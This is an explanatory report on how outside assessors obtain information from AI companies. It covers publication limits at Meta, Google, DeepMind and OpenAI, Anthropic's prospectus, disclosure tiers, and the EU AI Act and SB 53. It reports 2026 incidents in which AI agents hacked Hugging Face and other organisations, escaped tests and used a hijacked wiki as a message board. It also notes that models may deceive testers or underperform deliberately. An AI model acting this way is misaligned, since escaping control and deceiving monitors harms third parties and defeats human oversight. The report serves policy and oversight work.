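Meta denies the allegations. A spokesperson, Dani Lever, said they rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", according to Briefly's *Meta curbed research about VR safety risks to kids, whistleblowers say*. Lever added that since the start of 2022 Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its headset division. Meta also said that privacy rules require it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

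The exhibits and testimony make this stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation, but people in a dispute with Meta chose which documents to hand over. Meta's figure of 180 approvals doesn't show how many proposals the company refused, or whether lawyers had narrowed the questions in those it approved. The privacy rules could explain some deletions without explaining the advice to write vaguely. The dispute was still going on in 2026, when Senator Chuck Grassley asked Meta to respond by August 5 to allegations that it had retaliated against whistleblowers.

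Even a complete set of internal reports may have gaps, so an assessor of AI systems should ask which studies the company turned down and which questions reviewers removed, as well as what the finished studies found. Legal privilege may prevent her from reading a researcher's messages to a lawyer, but it does not generally protect the underlying facts, so she can still ask for the test results.

### How publication policy tightened

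In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs, but held back the full version with 1.5 billion weights for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released a version less than a tenth of that size, then larger ones in May and August. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI called this a staged release. It also withheld the training data and code, but its paper described the architecture and how it had collected the text.

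The 2020 paper on GPT-3 was more informative than most system cards today. It gave the number of weights (175 billion), the share of training text drawn from each collection, and the training compute, about 3 × 10^23 operations.

Google staff told Dave and Dastin that in June 2020 the company added a review of "sensitive topics" to its standard check for trade secrets. Their story in Insurance Journal, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), lists topics including bias in Google's own services, China, Israel, the oil industry, religion and systems that recommend content. Google explained on an internal page that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

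In at least three cases, Google asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. Shortly before publication of one paper, on recommendation systems like YouTube's, a senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean they should "hide from the real challenges". A draft had listed concerns that such systems could promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version said instead that they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.

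This evidence is unusually good because the reporters saw the manager's message and could compare the draft with the published paper. Google declined to comment. The story appeared a few weeks after Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it, and said the paper did not meet its standards.

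OpenAI announced the next big change in March 2023, when it published its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The report gave many test results but left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the training method and how the company had assembled the data. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that competition was the more important of the two at that point. The company sold access to GPT-4 without explaining how it had built the model, whereas it had explained how it built GPT-2 but withheld the model itself.

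In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025), a repost of the story's opening, cites seven current and former research scientists who described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or papers that made its Gemini models look worse than others. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. Some could not be published at all, as ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* also reports.

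One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and competitors including OpenAI built their products on it. Judging by the remark, DeepMind's managers may fear that publishing will help competitors in the same way again. But in a fast-moving field, a six-month delay can mean that an outside assessor reads about a method only after the company has replaced it.

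The evidence on DeepMind is weaker than the evidence on Google's 2020 review because it consists mainly of what unnamed people told one newspaper, although seven separate accounts are hard to dismiss. The motives were also mixed. A current employee said DeepMind had blocked one paper that showed Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals, and another that revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, the latter because publishing it might look hostile. DeepMind said it remained committed to research and that its policy changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

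OpenAI faced a similar complaint about economics. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, left the company. Fortune reported that OpenAI disbanded the team he led and moved its economic researchers elsewhere. Brundage wrote that so many people at OpenAI now reviewed its publications, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. His account is more persuasive because he had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable.

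Tom Cunningham, an economist on the research team at OpenAI, left in September 2025. In his farewell message, he described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. In December, WIRED reported, citing four people, that OpenAI had become more guarded about studies of AI's economic harms. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had told staff after Cunningham left that the company should build solutions as well as point out problems.

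OpenAI replied that its economists still published rigorous work, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. It had also hired a chief economist and broadened what the team studies. Kwon's message fits both accounts, because an employer can sincerely want research that leads to solutions while its staff conclude that bad news without a solution is unwelcome. An outsider would need a list of proposed studies and what became of each to choose between them.

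The changes of 2026 are easier to see in what companies released, such as the autumn's figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, than in their rules. OpenAI now brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own work, according to its page on the programme. This could make its economic research more independent, depending on who makes the final decision on publication. Google (2026) says that its approach to responsible AI is "fully embedded" in research and product development, but an assessor can't learn from such a general statement who can stop a paper.

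### Anthropic's prospectus

No rule comparable to those for US share offerings requires directors to sign a system card. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. Securities law prescribes much of the content. The chief executive, the finance chief and most of the board must sign the statement, and investors can sue them over important errors or omissions.

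Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and amended it a week later. It gave outside assessors some technical details that the system cards had left out, mainly about computing infrastructure. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter. The company also disclosed deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX, plans to set up its own data centres, and software that distributes work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Anthropic had already said in 2025 that it used Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips. The spending figure was more useful because Anthropic had previously disclosed so little about its computing power.

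Many related figures are still missing. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, listed the gaps in the amended filing. (A token is a small piece of text, the unit in which Anthropic bills most use of its models.)

| Subject | What Anthropic disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its models | Revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | Number of tokens processed; revenue and cost per token |
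| Computing capacity | Future commitments and major suppliers | How much suppliers have delivered, and how much is in use |
| Cloud partners | More than 40% of revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Revenue through each partner, payments to each, and the contracts for computing power |

Strauss and O'Reilly think SEC rules already require Anthropic to file the contracts. They want the SEC to set a standard for token figures, as it does for oil companies, which must report how much they produce and what a barrel costs. They are writing about investors, but token volumes would also help a safety assessor estimate how often a model gives harmful answers, since ten in a million conversations is a much higher rate than ten in a billion.

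The spending figures say little about any single model. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose that an hour on one chip costs $3. A training run of 10^26 operations, on 50,000 chips for about 1,400 hours, would then cost:

50,000 × 1,400 × $3 = $210 million

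That is about 2% of the quarter's spending. The rest could include several more runs of that size or none, along with experiments and the cost of serving customers. Forecasters were still guessing how much compute went into individual Claude models until Kaplan's statement in December, so they apparently could not work it out from the prospectus.

Even the totals for future commitments differ between sources. Forlini counts between $542 billion and $567 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion from the same filing, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives $895.4 billion after the amendment. Forlini lists the SpaceX deals and $125.2 billion in data-centre leases separately. Adding them would bring her total to about $800 billion, so she and Mowshowitz may have counted different things.

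The section on risks runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Legal review of a prospectus works in the opposite direction from legal review of a system card. Lawyers have reason to add warnings, because a company that has warned investors about a danger is better placed to defend itself if the danger materialises. For example, ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*, quotes Anthropic's warning that courts have not settled how copyright law applies to training data.

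The length of a company's warnings is a poor guide to its candour, however. Mills calls Anthropic's warnings the wildest in the history of share offerings, while Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down the danger and mentions the risk to human survival only briefly. Mowshowitz finds the business plan more revealing. In it, Anthropic says it intends to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and expects to lose to competitors if it fails to do so. An assessor could compare that statement with how the company describes the same work in its risk reports.

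Some parts of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) are better verified than others. Auditors checked the accounts for 2025, but not those for the first nine months of 2026. The descriptions of technology are the company's own. The cover states that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has passed judgement on the document's accuracy.

An omission may also have an innocent explanation. The first version had no full third-quarter results, and some readers accused Anthropic of hiding them. Mowshowitz replied that 26 days was too short to prepare such figures to the required standard, and correctly predicted that they would appear in the next version. That amendment also added text on AI safety, according to Rijo.

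A company's IPO filings can give an outside assessor a dated series of drafts, which a system card rarely does. Companies can first submit a prospectus confidentially, but they must make the drafts public at least 15 days before they start presenting the offering to investors (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026). After its review, the SEC normally publishes its staff's questions and the company's answers. An assessor can compare these documents to see what the company first wrote, what the SEC challenged and what the company then changed.

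## Which details should be public and which shared in confidence

A company may have both selfish and good reasons for keeping a detail secret. Publishing the detail might destroy its commercial value, help attackers, speed up rival developers or expose someone's private information. A duty to publish might also discourage the company from looking for problems. Each of these reasons is much stronger for some details than for others, and most are reasons against publishing a detail but not against showing it to an outside assessor who has promised to keep it confidential.

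### Testing the reasons for secrecy

Commercial value is a strong reason to protect weights and training methods. A competitor who obtained the weights could run the model without paying to build it, and one who learned the training method might build something similar for less. The reason is weaker for the amount of compute used in training, because a rival can learn something from that figure but can't train a model with it. It is weaker still for incident records, because although a company may lose customers when an incident becomes known, its interest in hiding a defect from buyers doesn't deserve protection.

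The risk that disclosure will help attackers matters most for safeguards. Wording that gets past a filter should clearly stay secret until the flaw is fixed, but it is harder to decide whether a safeguard's general design should be secret too. Cryptographers have long assumed that attackers will learn how a system works, so they design it so that only the key has to stay secret. AI safeguards are not yet that robust. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), training a model to behave well often changes it only superficially and leaves harmful abilities within reach. Companies therefore have some reason to keep the details of their filters private, but little reason to withhold the failure rate, since attackers already know that filters fail.

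Disclosing a training method that helps rival developers may harm the public as well as the company. If a careless developer catches up with a careful one, dangerous capabilities spread sooner and everybody has less time to prepare. Cotra (2026), one of the field's strongest advocates of openness, concedes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that opening up all AI research would mean giving up much of the American lead over China. But the public benefits when rivals copy a safety method, such as a good way of monitoring AI agents. Unfortunately, many methods, such as post-training, make a model both safer and more useful, and a rival could use a full description of them for either purpose.

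Withholding details for privacy protects people other than the company. Logs contain users' conversations, and training data may contain personal details that nobody agreed to publish. A company can often remove names or publish totals, so privacy seldom justifies withholding a whole record. But some legal limits apply to confidential sharing too. Brundage and colleagues point out that privacy law restricts access to some datasets and export controls may stop a company from showing certain information to foreign nationals.

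Requiring companies to publish every bad result could discourage them from running the tests. Something like this may have happened at Meta, if the employees are right that it tightened its rules on sensitive research because of a leak. The worry is most serious for dangerous-capability results and incident records, where the company decides how hard to look. But it is at least as good an argument for requiring the tests as for keeping the results secret. Brundage and colleagues also think that companies expecting an independent review may invest in better safeguards earlier.

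Secrecy also creates bad incentives. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that the company seems to have known about this many months before the public did. A LessWrong commentary, *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, argues that outsiders know about severe internal failures at OpenAI only because the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. That is hard to prove, but a company can keep quiet about problems on its own machines more easily than about problems on someone else's.

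### The case for confidential audits

Brundage and colleagues think publication alone can't give people well-founded trust in the most advanced AI systems, partly because of confidentiality and the need for expert reading. Another reason is that the company writes the public account, so it is assessing its own work. That account rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether the result would hold under other conditions, or whether somebody softened or left out a bad finding. A longer system card by the same people would have the same weakness.

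The proposed independent audits have precedents, since companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers, security testers and product-testing laboratories. The board, the executives and sometimes a regulator would get the full audit report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. Customers could rely on one shared assessment instead of each trying to evaluate the model.

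The company could still refuse to show something, but Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions if it refuses without a good reason. Similarly, a financial auditor who can't get enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

They also expect public information to become less useful over time, for several reasons. Companies may use their most dangerous models only in-house, or sell versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers, so tests of the public product will miss them. As criminals and hostile states misuse AI more, developers will publish less about its weaknesses. Some already withhold details of how a model might help with chemical or biological weapons. Systems made of many interacting models will be harder to understand from their final answers. More capable models may also deceive their testers or deliberately perform badly.

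All this requires readers to trust the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to expose enormous frauds, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They also say that auditing needs meaningful standards, which don't yet exist for some risks.

### The case for publishing the evidence

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in her own name, discusses the risk that humanity loses control of AI in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An auditor needs a claim to check, but Cotra thinks that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions.

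There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training made the model trustworthy or only taught it to do well on those tests. An evaluator who reads the evidence and announces that the risk is low is relying on judgement calls that another expert might make differently.

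Cotra concludes that the field needs far more evidence before it needs people to verify claims. She wants outside investigators to propose hypotheses about the risk, find creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

She expects publication to help companies learn from one another, which they need to do before they can agree on standards. Staff at AI companies tell her that they read competitors' system cards and risk reports for practical ideas about training and monitoring, but that the documents rarely go into enough detail. Private sharing between competitors is legally and socially awkward, and she says attempts to organise it have proved very difficult. She also expects publication to bring in outside scientists, who would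 suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from speed than a company's employees do.

The third benefit is a lower risk that auditors will be captured by the companies they assess. If evaluators have to show their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are competent, and a company gains less by choosing a friendly evaluator.

Cotra's argument draws on METR's experience with its 2026 risk report on four companies. She says METR had to justify each question in advance by showing an obvious link to the risk of AI acting against its developer's wishes. It could ask whether the companies' models reasoned in "neuralese", meaning internal signals that people can't read, instead of English. All four companies said they did not use such designs, which is useful to know. But METR couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail,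 so it had little chance of discovering a danger it hadn't already thought of.

Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the material, because the companies had not yet decided what to redact. When the group could talk to more of their peers, new considerations came up immediately. Confidentiality therefore affected the quality of the analysis as well as how much the public learned.

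In the same essay, Cotra considers the opposite extreme. *Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes an agreement between the United States and China under which anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. The weights would still be inaccessible, even to the researchers, and customer data would stay private. Cotra likes the idea but doesn't expect it to happen, because it would wipe out some of the world's most valuable intellectual property. She thinks a more limited system built on outside auditing is more likely.

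The two positions overlap, and differ mainly over how far readers should have to rely on an evaluator's judgement. Brundage and colleagues, who include three METR staff, say that companies could and should publish more. Cotra accepts some redactions to protect intellectual property, and METR itself explained its methods in its report on the Hugging Face incident but did not publish its prompts or code.

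Whether a detail should be public or shared in confidence probably depends on the claim it supports. An auditor can check a compute figure against the logs, and readers lose little by not seeing the logs themselves. But two competent people might read the same transcripts and disagree about whether a model is likely to escape human control. Cotra's argument is strongest for claims like this, although publishing a detailed account of how a company monitors its agents could help someone get around the monitoring.

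### How much METR and the Frontier Model Forum would share

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, and it asked companies to publish their policies rather than everything. It wanted the policies to explain how a company will decide whether to scale up its models, how it will disclose dangerous capabilities, and how it will limit the risks from models that only its staff use. METR also wanted much stronger protection for whistleblowers, because otherwise the public would have little assurance that companies follow the policies.

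IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report should argue that this use is safe.

METR treats some information as suitable for a wide audience. Its staff contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should share to show that their tests are rigorous, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). The standard so far focuses on chemical and biological weapons. METR's *AI Action Plan Comment*, a submission to the US government, recommends preparing measures such as mandatory reporting of training runs above a certain size, in case they become necessary.

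Other information may need to go only to the assessor. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. This access was modest, and METR had to take the answers largely on trust, but such a checklist may be enough to rule out an honest misunderstanding.

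Companies have no agreed standard for what an assessor should see, or for the separate question of what the public should see. After its 2026 risk report, METR said future assessments should have clearer standards for both. It also acknowledged that it had set a relatively high bar for challenging the companies' redactions.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees a more limited role for outsiders. In its August 2025 report, it says that outside assessments can complement a company's own safety work but do not replace it, and it recommends them "where appropriate". Assessors can confirm the company's results, for example by repeating a test that came close to a danger threshold. They can also apply their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards, or supply expertise the company lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons. The report describes the practices of the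 Forum's members and sets no binding standard, and it does not cover broader auditing.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, while protecting training data and weights. Assessors should show that they can keep secrets before they receive any. This is sound, because every additional person with access is another possible leak. But applying that standard requires knowing in advance what is necessary, and in practice the company mostly decides. METR's questionnaire worked in much the same way, and an open-ended question about training was among the things that had to be left out.

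### Sorting nine details

The industry's most concrete guidance on disclosure, the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, covers only tests of whether AI could help someone create a biological threat. Under its proposed tiers, the public would learn the research question, general method, main findings and limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, would also get detailed methods and full accounts of how an attack might work. Specific weaknesses, training data and private datasets would go only to those who need them to manage the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency.

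These are defaults. Eight of the 18 items on the list can move to another tier depending on what the test finds.

The table sorts other kinds of detail in a similar way, using the same imaginary company, which spent nine days testing its model on 40 questions about toxins and found a wording that got past its safeguards. "Confidential" means that an outside assessor sees the detail under an agreement, and "withheld" means that she doesn't normally receive it.

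| Detail | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test results with and without safeguards, and the nine days of testing | Public | Readers need them to judge the company's safety claim, and they teach an attacker very little |
| Total training compute | Public | Forecasters and regulators use it, and it doesn't show a rival how to build the model |
| Summary of each serious incident | Public | Outsiders may have suffered harm or need to protect themselves |
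| The 40 questions and the model's answers | Confidential | The answers could help a poisoner, and published questions may enter training data and spoil the test |
| Training method | Confidential | Rivals would benefit, but the method may explain dangerous behaviour |
| Full list of data sources | Confidential | It has commercial value and may reveal personal or hazardous material |
| Rules and settings of the safety filter | Confidential | Attackers could use them, but an assessor needs them to find gaps |
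| The wording that gets past the filter | Withheld until fixed | Anyone who read it could use it immediately |
| A copy of the weights | Withheld | A thief could strip out the safeguards, and nobody could recall the copy |

Several of these choices are debatable. Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum want more openness about test results when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need to check such a claim, and the details are less hazardous if it is true. Under the brief, researchers could publish little beyond the overall level of risk if the model has crossed a danger threshold. That is understandable, but it gives the public the least information about the most dangerous models. In the toxin example, publishing both results while keeping the questions confidential seems a better compromise.

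Experts also disagree about how much to reveal about how testers try to bring out a model's abilities, for instance by giving it extra tools or further training. Many experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted to publish these methods, but they didn't reach a consensus. The brief suggests that companies could instead publish the number of hours spent. Readers could then tell a serious attempt from a quick one without learning how to repeat it.

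People disagree more about training data. The Frontier Model Forum would withhold the specific data that improves a model's performance on biology tests, even from trusted networks, but would let a company announce that it had excluded a subject such as virology. An assessor who wants to know whether the exclusion worked needs more than the announcement, but might accept searching the training data on the company's own machines. An author who suspects the company of copying her books would want the list of sources made public.

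The entry for the training method is a compromise that will probably satisfy neither side. Cotra would ideally make the method public, while a company following the minimum-necessary rule might show an assessor only a few paragraphs. The weights are less contentious for closed models, since even *Plan A* would withhold them, but the makers of Qwen and DeepSeek publish theirs. An assessor who isn't given a copy of the weights could still experiment on them inside the company's systems.

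The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing the trick of wording more widely after the company has fixed the flaw, or after a set period such as 12 months. A deadline prevents a company from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it, but attackers may then learn about a flaw they can still exploit. An assessor whose job is to attack the safeguards may need to know about the flaw much sooner, so that she doesn't spend time rediscovering it.

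After an incident, the dispute is about when to publish and in how much detail. A company may want to finish its own inquiry before publishing anything, partly because early accounts are often wrong. METR acknowledges that a full outside investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, and much of that material would have to stay confidential. METR suggests narrower initial investigations could give the public the basic facts sooner.

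## Using the law to obtain information

An outside assessor may be able to use the law to get details that a company refuses to share. In the European Union, California and, from January 2027, New York, developers of the most capable models must disclose some information. These rules make companies publish some details and report others to officials, but almost none let an independent evaluator or academic demand information herself. What an assessor can get therefore depends largely on whether she works for a regulator, for a business that uses the model, or for neither.

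### Documents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. *Article 53* requires a company that puts such a model on the market to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. An annex sets the minimum contents, including many details that the Transparency Index found missing from the public record: the model's size and architecture, where the training data came from and how the company selected it, the training compute, and the energy used.

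The company has to hand over this file only when the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, asks for it. National regulators can ask the AI Office to request it for them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Officials must protect any trade secrets in the file, so the Commission may know a model's training compute while forecasters still have to estimate it.

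Businesses that build products on a model get a shorter file, which should help them understand what the model can and can't do. *Article 53*, as reproduced by RGPD, lets the developer protect trade secrets and confidential business information. An auditor hired to check a hospital's chatbot could ask the hospital for this file, but the hospital's contract with the developer may forbid sharing it.

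The general public gets a summary of the content used for training. The Commission's template from July 2025 requires companies to name the large public datasets they used, to say whether they also used licensed, customer or AI-generated data, and to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by volume. Small companies can list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. An author can find out whether a company scraped a large pirate library, but not whether it took her book. An assessor worried about biological weapons learns less, because the template doesn't require companies to list the hazardous subjects they filtered out.

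Developers of free and open-source models must publish the summary too, but they can skip the other two files unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how companies can comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signing it is voluntary, but gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. In 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

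Signatories agree to test a new model themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. A company can skip the independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked for evaluators early and found nobody qualified. After release, it should give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is the closest that European rules come to a right of access for independent assessors, though the company chooses which assessors get access.

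The company sends its full framework and model reports to the AI Office. It publishes summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may omit anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. In the toxin example, the AI Office might see both failure counts, and the public only a statement that the safeguards worked well.

### What the Commission can demand

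The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and information, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have another year to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

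Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a company's model if the documents don't show whether the company has complied. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a formal alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission has to explain the purpose of its request for access to the model and set a deadline.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to the source code, the weights, and the machines that run the model for such an evaluation, as well as the ability to change the model's state during use. The Commission may request at least as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also make the company turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company can't work out what they are looking for.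 On paper, this is far more access than METR got from its questionnaires.

The Commission may appoint outside assessors as independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They can apply through a public call, and the Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI company in at least the past 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically rule anyone out, but it may count against some of the evaluators with the most experience of leading models. Appointed experts may see more than they ever have before, but they must keep business secrets confidential, so they may be able to publish less.

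A company can't keep a whole file secret just by marking it confidential. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which reproduces the regulation, the Commission can require a reason for each claim of secrecy, a version with the secrets blacked out, and a short description of each deletion. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may assume the documents contain no secrets. It may also publish information the company considers secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must first give the company at least a week to object.

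Under these rules, an assessor who voluntarily gives documents to the Commission agrees that the company under investigation may get access to them. The Commission can let only the company's outside lawyers and technical experts see the confidential parts, but she should probably get advice before sending anything that identifies an employee who helped her.

It is hard to predict how often the Commission will use these powers. Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

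### Whether the AI Act covers internal tests

The first big test of the Commission's powers concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three other organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. These requests may be the most useful development in the case so far for assessors, because the answers should include details that the companies chose not to volunteer.

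On December 4, Bloomberg reported, in a story Reuters also carried, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

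The AI Act may not cover what happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test, and some lawyers think it does not. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market, and Article 2 excludes research and testing before that point. On this reading, an agent that escapes from a company's test of an unreleased model is a matter for the criminal law or a lawsuit by the victim, and the AI Office can't demand the records.

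Article 2 makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but this may not cover the incidents, even though an agent that hacks a real company is operating outside the lab. The Act defines such testing as something a developer does to gather data about how a system performs, and neither company meant to test its agents on other people's computers. The Commission may have a stronger case under Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources seem to have had something like this in mind when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

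Whether the exemption helps a company may depend on which models were involved. It applies before a model goes on the market, so it would help little if the company was testing a model it already sold.

If the exemption does cover escapes from internal tests, the Commission will have the least power over models that only a company's staff use, which are the ones outsiders know least about.

### California's SB 53

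The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise the catastrophic risks they assessed, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can include this summary in a system card.

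A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An assessor can use these descriptions to tell whether the company removed a way to bypass its safeguards or a disappointing test result. But the law requires only summaries, so a company can often leave out a disappointing result without redacting anything.

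The law also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An assessor who finds that a published claim contradicts the evidence can report it to the state's attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about 12 minutes of Anthropic's 2026 revenue.

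Other information goes only to officials. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. California's public-records law doesn't apply to these reports, so an assessor can't request copies. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an annual report on the incidents without naming the companies.

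The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody gets hurt, but only if it does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting.

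The compute threshold leaves another gap. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models fall below it, so SB 53 doesn't require risk summaries for them. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but assessors can't rely on the law to guarantee them. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definition, taking into account whether outsiders can verify which models it covers, which they mostly can't do now.

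Employees may be a better source than documents. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger or a violation. A company can't use a contract to stop them. But this protection doesn't cover telling an outside assessor, and it probably doesn't cover an embedded evaluator who works for another organisation. Such an evaluator may have to rely on the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets individuals reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

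### Training data and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 covers many more companies than SB 53 because it has no threshold for compute or revenue. Since January 2026, developers who offer a generative AI system to Californians have had to post documentation about its training data, even for systems released as far back as 2022. This must include a high-level summary of the datasets, covering their sources or owners, approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of them. The law exempts some systems used for security, aircraft and national defence, but it has no exception for trade secrets.

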